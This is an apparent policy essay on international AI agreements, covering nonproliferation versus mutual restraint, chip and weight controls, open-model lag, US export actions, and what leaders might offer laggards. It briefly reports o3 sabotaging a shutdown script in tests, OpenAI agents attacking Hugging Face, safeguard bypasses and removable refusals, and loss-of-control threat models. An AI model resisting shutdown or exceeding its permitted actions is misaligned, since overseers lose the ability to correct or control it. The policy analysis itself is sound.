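Even if leaders would sign only nonproliferation bargains, those bargains might not be worth having. The table compares what nonproliferation and mutual restraint would do about four dangers.

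| Danger | Nonproliferation bargain | Mutual restraint among leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by newcomers | Reduces it by keeping the number of states with frontier AI small | Does little unless outsiders are bound too |
| Accidents caused by racing | Reduces them if the leader's closest rival joins | Reduces them directly |
| Loss of control over the leader's own systems | Does nothing directly, though it may give the leader more time | Reduces it if the limits cover the riskiest research |
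| Domination by the leader | May make it worse by removing rivals | Reduces it between the parties, but they could still dominate everyone else |

A nonproliferation bargain helps most against misuse, because fewer frontier programmes means fewer places from which someone could steal weights or release a model without safeguards. But the leader would probably offer access to its own models in return, which could bring back some of the danger. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had breached about four. The AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign. The attackers could do this without a frontier model of their own because they had access to an American one.

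Mutual restraint between the United States and China would do little about this. It might even help newcomers catch up by slowing the frontier.

A nonproliferation bargain does not address the danger illustrated by the Hugging Face attack. The agents belonged to OpenAI, a leading developer in the leading country, so keeping frontier AI out of every other country would not have prevented the attack. Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. A bargain could help indirectly if a leader with no foreign rival took more care. But the leader would not have to, and American companies would still be competing with one another.

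Domination is a danger inside the leading country as well. If superintelligence gave a state power over all others, the few people who controlled the technology would have similar power over their fellow citizens. A nonproliferation bargain would not limit them, while mutual restraint would at least delay anyone's gaining such power.

The agreements that would do most about these last two dangers are also the hardest to reach. In Kumari's account, Amodei thinks an agreement with China must have strong verification, or be narrow enough that a breach would not give the violator an overwhelming military advantage. His modest options include prohibiting certain dangerous uses, testing models for acute risks and setting up a standards body. A more ambitious option is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. He considers a broad limit on the rate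 of AI development much harder, because the incentive to break it could be enormous. In November he called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The speed limit is the most interesting of these because it would directly address the danger of losing control without stopping all progress. In his November essay, Amodei proposes it as a principle for legislation on frontier AI. A country could adopt such a law without waiting for its rivals, but the law would become part of mutual restraint only if a rival accepted a similar limit.

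### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) challenges the premise that leaders gain little from limits by accepting what advocates of racing believe. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even nuclear-armed rivals without fear of retaliation, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who holds both should fear the race itself, for three reasons.

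If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have strong reasons to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. China would have no such reasons if it had not realised what was at stake, but then the United States would have nobody to race against. The United States could try to work in secret, though the data centres and their power supply would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Espionage would make an attack less likely, since China would not need to destroy a project it could copy, but copying would also erase the American lead.

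The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman reason that a decisive advantage could come only from a very sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden jump would leave the least time to develop methods of control, and a system strong enough to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped. The third danger is that the people who control the project could overthrow the democracy it was meant to protect.

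Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states face a "trust dilemma". They illustrate it with a game in which each state scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would do better by racing, whatever its rival did.

On these scores, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance, about 11 per cent, that the other will do the same. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that verification need not be close to perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the reward for racing alone. If a state valued that at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be at least 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. At any value above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the state does better by racing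 however much it trusts its rival.

Whether winning alone is worth 2 or 11 depends on what states want. Katzke and Futerman assume that states want security, but they also quote Amodei's 2024 call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government with that aim might prefer winning alone to a safe draw.

The assumption that states are well informed is also doubtful. Astral Codex Ten claims that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and are content to stay a year or two behind while they use AI in factories and weapons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that American companies have promoted a picture of a race that may misrepresent China's aims. Katzke and Futerman could answer that an uninformed China gives the United States no reason to race. That is reasonable, but the leading state might still hurry to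 finish before its rival understood the stakes.

Some signs suggest that the two governments share a concern. Before their talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development, though it did not expect a treaty. The White House has since announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but imposes no limits.

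The game also gives both states the same scores, so it leaves out unequal power. Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples could be adapted to include it. In that example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if America holds back, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. But a longer American lead should make China less likely to succeed. If China's chance fell to 5 per cent, holding back would be safer.

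A leader that cares only about survival has more reason to limit itself as its lead grows, contrary to the argument from unequal power. If the leader wants to win, a larger lead gives it more reason to carry on.

Katzke and Futerman compare mutual restraint with a race and don't consider a nonproliferation bargain. But on their assumptions, China could hardly accept one, because no supply of older technology would make up for leaving the United States able to defeat it at will. A country with no nuclear deterrent to lose might accept the bargain, especially if it already relied on one of the leading AI powers for protection.

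### The fear that limits would help China

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, think China would welcome a treaty limiting AI that it did not intend to obey. Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey the limits, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies do not. They add that China is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

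Their second point holds even if nobody cheats. If both countries accept the same ceiling on the compute used to train a model, the leader reaches it first and has to stop, while the laggard can keep growing until it reaches the ceiling too. An equal ceiling therefore closes part of the gap. Negotiators could avoid this by setting the two ceilings in a ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922, or by placing an equal limit on the speed of progress instead of its level. China would probably resist both, because they would preserve its disadvantage.

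The evidence that rivals cheat is mixed. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but the victors imposed that treaty without accepting the same limits, so it is a poor test of mutual restraint. Soviet violations, above all the secret biological weapons programme, are better evidence. But Japan gave formal notice before it left the naval treaties. The record justifies insisting on verification but doesn't show that every rival will cheat.

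Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because the same model can draft a legal document and a phishing campaign. Katzke and Futerman largely agree about AI in general, which they also think states could not control by treaty. They make an exception for superintelligence because building it would take the very largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet. The two pairs of authors therefore disagree about whether inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary frontier development. This looks difficult, since both use the same chips. Katzke and Futerman admit that telling them apart would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

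Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as possible and to go as fast as it can, instead of seeking a treaty. This policy is not a nonproliferation bargain, and it relies on export controls they describe as poorly enforced. They cite estimates that American and allied control over the main inputs could last five to ten years, and think strict enforcement could make it last ten. But if better enforcement can fix export controls, better monitoring might also make a treaty workable, at least for large concentrations of chips.

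Their policy would also not reduce the danger of losing control of AI. They warn that AI is developing a mind of its own, and cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven. According to a footnote, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this evidence. Denying chips to China would not make o3's American successors easier to switch off, and developing them as fast as possible would leave less time to learn how to do so.

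### When each form is favoured

A nonproliferation bargain is more likely when the laggard has no programme near the frontier and mainly wants AI for ordinary uses. The leader's controls must be strong enough to give it something to offer, but weak enough that the leader still wants the laggard's cooperation. Such a bargain is most useful if the main danger is misuse by many states or groups. These conditions hold for most third-tier states, though competition between American and Chinese suppliers will let those states demand more in return.

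Mutual restraint is more likely when the parties are close in power or unsure who would win, and when each can damage the other's plans. Both must also fear an uncontrolled AI, or a war over one, more than they want to win. The limits have to be easy to check, or narrow enough that one side could survive the other's cheating. Mutual restraint is more useful than nonproliferation if the main dangers are racing and loss of control. It also suits the United States and China better, because they are close enough in power and have enough leverage over each other. It is much less certain that they fear the same outcome more than they want to win, and Trump has so far talked mostly about winning.

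## Whether access to advanced AI can be denied

The nuclear states had something to withhold, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and few countries can make either. A country that leads in AI would need something similar. It could try to withhold chips, model weights, or the methods and skilled people needed to use them, but these differ greatly in how hard they are to keep from other countries.

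| Input | Who controls it | How it escapes | How an inspector would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Governments and a few licensed companies | Secret plants, sales by other states | Weigh it and measure the enrichment |
| Chips | American designers and a few manufacturers in allied countries | Smuggling, rented data centres | Count them and check where they are; their purpose is hard to establish |
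| Weights | The developer | Theft, open release | Often no way to tell, since a copy leaves the original in place |
| Methods and people | Nobody fully | Publications, job changes, distillation | Interviews and whistleblowers |

### Counting chips

Chips are the closest match to uranium. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that their supply chain is even more concentrated. Each kind of dual-use equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Controls could also be narrow, since he estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up only about one in 400,000 of all chips.

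Chips also go out of date. Uranium enriched in 1970 would still work in a bomb today, but a developer that can't buy each new generation of chips falls behind within a few years. A state that controls the supply can therefore punish a broken promise even after delivering chips, by withholding newer ones. The campaign site If Anyone Builds It, in its commentary on a draft treaty, recommends stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips, because a country that buys chips gets a few years of capacity, while one that buys the equipment could leave the treaty and keep producing them.

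Chips evade export controls mainly through smuggling. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warned that exporters and American officials had no reliable way to track chips after sale. Epoch's smuggling estimate suggests how many chips they failed to track.

One remedy is to verify each chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. The Center for AI Safety, which is campaigning for a US bill to require location checks, says that Nvidia agrees it could do this in software. It also says that on-site audits could cover data centres with no internet connection. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objects that the bill doesn't specify what happens if someone breaks into the chip's secure area or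 fakes the signals. Since a smuggler can't speed up a reply, the obvious way to cheat is to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer from a permitted place.

An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* points out that inspectors at a nuclear site can measure uranium enrichment, which is much higher for weapons than for power stations, but that they have no comparable measure at a data centre. Belfield describes a partial substitute, in which auditors send puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't answer in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors learn only whether the chip is in use, which protects the owner's secrets. But the method can't detect a training run on chips that the auditors don't know about.

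### Weights and open release

Weights are much harder to contain. A developer loses control of them once it publishes them or someone steals them. Belfield cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND, and in September 2024 he judged that no AI company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. Stopping a capable state would take the highest levels. The developer may never discover a theft, because copying leaves the original weights in place, whereas a nuclear inspector may notice that material is missing.

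Open release of a model makes theft unnecessary and is irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* stresses that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, block them or withdraw the model. Built-in refusals offer little protection. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese open-weight model refused most openly malicious questions about cyberattacks but none of ten tasks that involved building working exploits. Anyone running the model on their own machines can also remove the refusals.

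How much an open release gives away depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month average lag uses a fairly lenient test. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. It ran each comparison many times with resampled test scores and counted the open model as caught up if it won at least 5 per cent of them. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher would raise the lag to six months. Epoch also thinks its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best systems.

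In July, AISI estimated the leader's advantage in cyberattack at four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October estimate of six to seven months. All of these estimates put the advantage at less than a year.

### Methods, people and the falling need for compute

Know-how is the hardest input to control. A developer can't recall a paper it has published, and a researcher who changes jobs takes years of experience with them. Selling access to a model also lets rivals train their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. The leader can close suspicious accounts, but it has to show outputs to every customer it serves. This is a problem for a nonproliferation bargain that offers access as a reward, because the access may help the laggard build what it promised not to.

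*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and check how members use their chips. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The NPT is less intrusive because it bans making bombs but not studying physics. Enforcing the research ban would depend heavily on researchers reporting their colleagues, though large experiments would still need chips, whose use would be checked.

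Better methods also matter to chip controls because they reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with about 33 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new version of its R1 model that achieved almost the same score on Epoch's capability index with about 4 trillion trillion, or an eighth as many. Both scores have wide margins of error. Some of the saving may also come from distillation or from tuning the model to public tests, and DeepSeek's figure would leave out any compute that another company had spent on a model it learned from. The comparison therefore doesn't give a reliable rate of progress, but it shows how quickly a capability can come within reach of a developer with far fewer chips.

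The computing power needed for a given AI capability falls every year, so a limit on chips that keeps a capability out of a country's reach today may no longer do so in two years. This is probably the biggest difference from uranium, because physics sets a fixed minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb.

### How long one capability stayed closed

The delay was about four months for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released on 5 February 2026. It was then among the best models at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 16 June the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which both CAISI and AISI found to be about as good as Opus 4.6 on their cyber tests.

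| Date | Who could use cyber skills of this level |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic and its customers, under the company's safeguards and monitoring |
| 16 June 2026 | Anyone with access to suitable data-centre chips, with no safeguards they couldn't remove |
| About February 2027, if past trends hold | Owners of a powerful home computer |

The skills therefore stayed closed for 131 days. The last row extends an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's list that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. That finding was about general performance and may not hold for cyberattacks.

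The answer also depends on the task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's 70 short exercises but not on its longer simulated attacks. One of these required the model to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. By this measure, the ability to run a long attack remained limited to closed models for more than 131 days, though AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests.

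A large jump at the frontier can also widen the lag between frontier and open models. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a restricted group in April 2026, scored 57 per cent on CAISI's test of building browser exploits, while the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent. AISI warns that its lag estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match this jump as quickly as earlier ones. Restricted release probably helps preserve the lag, because rivals without access to a model can't train their own on its outputs.

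Suppose China had signed a nonproliferation bargain and nobody released any more open models near the frontier. An outsider would have to train its own. If it had a tenth of the necessary compute, and the amount needed fell to a third of its previous level each year, it could train one in just over two years without more chips. If the amount fell to an eighth each year, it would take 13 months. These rates are illustrative, and a determined government would also buy or smuggle more chips. But even 13 months is about three times the 131 days that Opus 4.6's skills were available only in closed models. Stopping open releases could therefore prolong denial more than another round of security improvements at American companies would.

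### What the United States has tried

The broadest American attempt to deny access to advanced AI was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, in its last week, and which never took effect. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, a scheme for approving trusted data centres, and controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The chip rules sorted countries into tiers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Britain, France and Japan, were exempt. About 120 countries faced import caps, and adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could get no chips.

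Under the rule, middle-tier countries would accept a limit on their computing power but would not have to give up building frontier AI. They were offered no lasting benefit in return, so the rule was denial with exemptions rather than a bargain. It also controlled closed weights but not open ones, although capabilities spread more easily through open weights.

The Biden administration wrote the tiered rule in January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, before any country had decided whether to accept the system, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, called the requirements stifling and announced other steps to tighten controls on chips. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s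 AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that enforcement staff were told not to apply the rule, and that a formal notice and a replacement were to follow.

US policy on selling chips to China has also been inconsistent. By June 2026, Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, was saying the administration's position was that America should sell advanced AI chips to China. CFR's calculation about the H200 shows how much such sales could matter. In these sales, the buyer pays for the chips without promising anything about AI.

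Ball was commenting on a much stricter measure. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

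Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of the same system, with extra safeguards on Fable so that the public could use it. Officials believed that users could bypass those safeguards and reach the system's cyber abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies Amazon as the source of the warning. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the flaws it found were minor, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without it. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but if it was right about GPT-5.5, the export control withheld little that foreigners couldn't get elsewhere.

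The ban lasted 18 days. In late June the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. The company also promised to work with the government on security for future models and to report malicious use, and the department reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions (AZB, *Anthropic Export Controls*).

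Anthropic made all these promises. The order set no conditions that a foreign government or customer could meet to regain access, so it could not have changed how any other country developed AI. A nonproliferation bargain would need such conditions.

The episode showed that a leader can cut off a closed model within hours, which nobody can do with chips already delivered or weights already published. But the ban affected American users as much as foreign ones. Four days into it, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a weaker model that no American order could withdraw. The American government's voluntary review of frontier models has a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the review covers certain closed models and, so far, apparently no open ones.

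### The Secure Chips Agreement

Unlike the American controls, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would set a condition for access that other states can meet. He proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety and security standards for frontier AI and check whether members' regulators enforce them. Under the agreement, members would promise not to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later met the standards could start buying these chips.

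Belfield sets out four stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity and an entry in a registry, which could begin with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Suppliers would then document every transfer, with physical audits to catch diversion. In the third stage, chips would carry security features that could confirm their location or limit how many of them work together. Members would not use the system to withhold chips from states outside the agency until the last stage. Governments could therefore build most of the system for ordinary export control and decide later whether to base a treaty on it.

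Belfield calls this an NPT for AI. It resembles the NPT's Article III, which allows nuclear exports only under inspection, but has no equivalent of Article II, in which most states gave up the bomb. A compliant member could still train frontier AI, and the agreement would become a nonproliferation bargain only if members also gave up that right. Elsewhere in his paper, Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies might concentrate frontier training in a joint project, which would move in that direction. "Chips for Peace", a similar plan published by the Institute for Law & AI, adds a commitment to share the benefits of safe frontier AI, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. It too works only if the United States and its allies can keep non-members away from chips and data centres.

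Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. In 2024 he judged that the smuggling was small and that a Chinese substitute for the chips was years away. His judgement about the substitute has held up better, given Epoch's later estimate of the smuggling.

He expects China to stay outside the agreement at first, because it is hostile to the chip controls and Western countries fear espionage. He answers the objection that this would antagonise Beijing by arguing that existing controls cut China off altogether, while his agreement would give it a way back in. That defence is reasonable, but China seems unlikely to let an agency made up of American allies certify its AI regulation. As long as China stays out, its developers can publish model weights that make the members' chip controls less useful.

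### Objections to the nuclear model

Many objections to an NPT for AI start from the properties of software. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus on the June ban. Girnus points to the 1990s, when the American government tried and largely failed to restrict exports of strong encryption. This precedent fits model weights much better than chips, because weights can be downloaded and chips have to be physically shipped.

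Kahn also reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, warned that the ban would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. If he is right, a control on models can spread the knowledge of how to build them. This risk is greatest when the rule excludes people by nationality, as the June order did.

Belfield considers the objection that the NPT unfairly divides the world into states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. He thinks importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had no effective frontier AI regulation when he wrote, might resent limits on their chips. His scheme is somewhat fairer than the NPT because any state can qualify by changing its rules, while no country can now become a recognised nuclear-weapon state. But the states with chip factories would still decide what counts as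 good behaviour.

These critics have a strong case against any plan to deny other countries a capability permanently. Supporters of denial can reply that a delay is enough. AISI makes a version of this argument when it describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have tools of the same quality. Anthropic did something similar when it first limited Mythos to partners that maintain critical software.

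The reply is sound for dangers that people can fix, but four to seven months may not be enough. Finding a flaw helps only once users have installed the fix, and old systems in hospitals or power stations can take years to update. The fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. Denying attackers an American model would not have prevented this. A few months of delay helps much less when no fix is available, such as when a model helps someone design a new disease.

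A short delay before comparable open models appear also limits what the leader can ask for in a nonproliferation bargain, because access to any particular capability is valuable only during that delay. Continuing access to the newest models is worth more, and large quantities of chips are worth more still, because an open model is of limited use to a country without the hardware to run many copies of it. The leader can probably withhold chips for years. But if China keeps publishing models close to the frontier, the United States will mainly be offering other countries computing power and a head start of several months, and it will have trouble getting a permanent promise in return.

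## What leaders would have to offer

A government weighing such a deal would compare it with what it could achieve outside. As an illustration, suppose a laggard agrees to give up frontier AI if

*qB* + *D* ≥ *pW* − *C*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Value of the leader's offer, beyond what the laggard could get anyway | 8 |
| *q* | Chance that the leader honours the offer | To be worked out |
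| *D* | Value to the laggard of the danger that the agreement removes | 1 |
| *p* | Chance of catching up outside the agreement | 0.1 |
| *W* | Value of catching up | 100 |
| *C* | Cost of trying | 4 |

The values are invented. This laggard has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 100 by catching up, and trying costs 4, so trying is worth 6. The reduced danger from an agreement is worth 1, so the offer has to supply the other 5. An offer worth 8 is enough if the laggard thinks the leader is at least 62.5 per cent likely to honour it (*q* = 0.625). The laggard may doubt that, because a leader that keeps pulling ahead loses less by breaking its promises. If the laggard's chance of catching up is only 5 per cent, trying is worth 1, and the reduced danger alone can be enough for it to join.

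A leader would have to offer a close rival much more. If a laggard has a 30 per cent chance of catching up, trying is worth 26 to it, and it would want an offer worth 25 even if it fully trusted the leader. That is five times what a laggard with a 10 per cent chance would want. The required offer rises faster than the chance of success because the cost of trying stays the same. That cost may even be lower for a close rival, which has already built its laboratories and trained its researchers.

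However, a race between near equals is probably the most dangerous kind, so both should value an end to it more, which reduces what the leader must offer. If *D* were 10 for the close rival, the offer needed would fall from 25 to 16. A leader can increase *D* by limiting its own work, which may be a smaller sacrifice than a gift large enough to satisfy a country like China.

Leaders would sometimes have to offer distant states something too. A national AI programme trains engineers and supports local firms even if it never reaches the frontier, which lowers its net cost. If these benefits brought *C* down to zero, a laggard with a 5 per cent chance of catching up would want an offer worth at least 4. Leaders also want other things from these states. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), suggests that a leader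 might share AI in return for diplomatic support or help in enforcing its export controls.

Only benefits that the laggard would otherwise miss count towards *B*. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) distinguishes deliberate sharing from the spread of AI through ordinary markets. If markets would have supplied a model anyway, promising it adds nothing to *B*. A leader could make the promise count by first restricting the model and then offering to lift the restriction. Dennis and colleagues regard that as a form of coercion, because the laggard would be giving something up to regain what it could previously buy.

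### Seven possible offers

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into access to AI systems, the resources for building them, and money. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American strategy, adds a say in decisions, security guarantees and US promises of self-restraint. It also distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient.

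| Offer | What the laggard gains | Can the leader withdraw it? | Does it help the laggard build frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models through an online service | Advanced AI without the cost of developing it | Yes, within hours | A little, through distillation |
| Weights | A model it can run and alter itself | No | Yes |
| Chips and data centres | Computing power for many purposes | Rented computing, yes; delivered chips, only by withholding newer ones | Yes, a great deal |
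| Money | Whatever it needs most | Future payments only | Yes, if it buys chips or hires researchers |
| A vote over rules | Influence over how others develop AI | With difficulty, if a treaty guarantees the vote | Only if it exposes secrets |
| Security guarantees | Protection against attack | Yes, though other allies would notice | Not directly |
| Limits on the leader | Less danger from the leader's AI | Yes, by resuming the work | Not directly, but they make catching up easier |

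An online service is the easiest of these to provide, but it can be expensive for users. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that sending a million tokens (word fragments) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18, or about 9 per cent of a month's output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, and a leader could lower them further with subsidies. But about a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection, so in many countries free access would be of little use without cables, power stations and cheap devices. A leader could pay for those too, with little risk of helping anyone reach the frontier.

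The leader can enforce a bargain by threatening to cut off the recipient's access to the service, but it can also use this threat to press unrelated demands. A country whose hospitals and tax offices run on a foreign model would find it hard to refuse a demand about trade or voting at the United Nations. Segal warns that companies could make the same threat against weaker states in disputes over taxation or content moderation.

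Handing over weights would end this dependence, and with it the leader's leverage over the recipient. Suppose the weights raised the laggard's chance of catching up from 10 to 15 per cent. Leaving the agreement would then be worth 11 instead of 6, and the laggard would keep the weights even if it left. A bargain can last only if most of the offer's value lies in what the leader has yet to deliver.

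*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations old, or narrow models for tasks such as healthcare. An old general-purpose model is of little use to a recipient that can download an equally good open-weight one. Narrow models are more promising because a system that reads chest scans, for example, can be valuable to a health ministry, while its engineers would learn little from it about training a frontier model.

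Chips are worth more to most recipients, but they're also the most useful thing a leader could give a state that planned to cheat. Rented computing is safer than delivered chips. Dennis and colleagues describe two kinds, direct use of the hardware and ready-made tools for building applications. They see advantages in both for development, but the ready-made tools suit a nonproliferation bargain much better because the provider decides what the hardware can run. A leader might also promise computing power for running existing models but not for training new ones.

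A data centre in the laggard's territory brings jobs and some protection against a sudden cut-off, but the laggard's government could seize it. Building it in the leader's territory avoids that risk but leaves the laggard as dependent as before.

Recipients can spend money on whatever they need, including things unrelated to AI. One option that Dennis and colleagues discuss is the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. Another is for a public body to buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. Dividends would grow as AI became more valuable, so recipients would share in the leader's success. But dividends would not fix the weakness that Stafford and Trager found in payment deals, because the laggard would still fall further behind.

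Voters may also object to sharing AI profits. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries met the UN target of spending 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid of all kinds.

A vote on the rules would give laggards influence that money and technology do not. According to a UN count cited by Dennis and colleagues, 118 countries took part in none of seven recent international initiatives on AI governance. The value of a seat depends on how much the body can decide. A leader gives up almost nothing by offering laggards a place on an ethics panel, but giving them a say in whether it may deploy its next model would be real power sharing. Belfield's joint project for the United States and its allies would go further, since its members would help run frontier AI development.

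A seat in an international body can give a state access to other states' secrets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) mentions a widespread belief that some states used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. It proposes reducing this danger by having each government inspect its own companies, while an international body checks the regulators instead of the laboratories.

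Security guarantees don't have this problem, and they probably did more than civilian nuclear technology to keep American allies from building the bomb. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests extending nuclear protection to more countries, or sharing defences against missiles, cyberattacks and biological weapons. But such an offer would appeal mainly to countries that fear somebody other than the United States. Since the United States is the country China most needs protection from, China could hardly rely on American guarantees.

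Narrower help, such as safety information, might be acceptable. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States gives China data on objects in orbit so that satellites don't collide. The two governments could also share warnings about software flaws or dangerous diseases, since an accident in either country would harm both. These warnings would improve safety, but they would be worth far less to China than its AI programme.

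For China, the most valuable offers are probably chips and limits on the United States. *Sharing the AI Windfall* mentions American commitments to forgo certain offensive abilities or to build AI that refuses commands to threaten other states. It argues that ordinary benefits are unlikely to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China would worry that the United States might take its concession and keep full control of the technology. American limits would address that worry more directly than benefits would, and would make the agreement at least partly one of mutual restraint.

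### Rewards for joining and penalties for staying out

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) combines several of these offers in a proposed coalition whose members would accept common safety rules. The states that gained most from AI would have to contribute to the others. Recipients could choose from options including subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power for running them, training and cash. The paper also proposes that recipients help write the terms from the start, because O'Keefe thinks many developing countries have good reason to feel that the IAEA's technical aid fell short of its promises.

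O'Keefe sees the same conflict between generosity and control. He writes that benefits must be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", but leaves open how to achieve both. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to the coalition's chips and models. That penalty would be more effective against states that had received mostly services than against those that already had model weights and large stocks of hardware.

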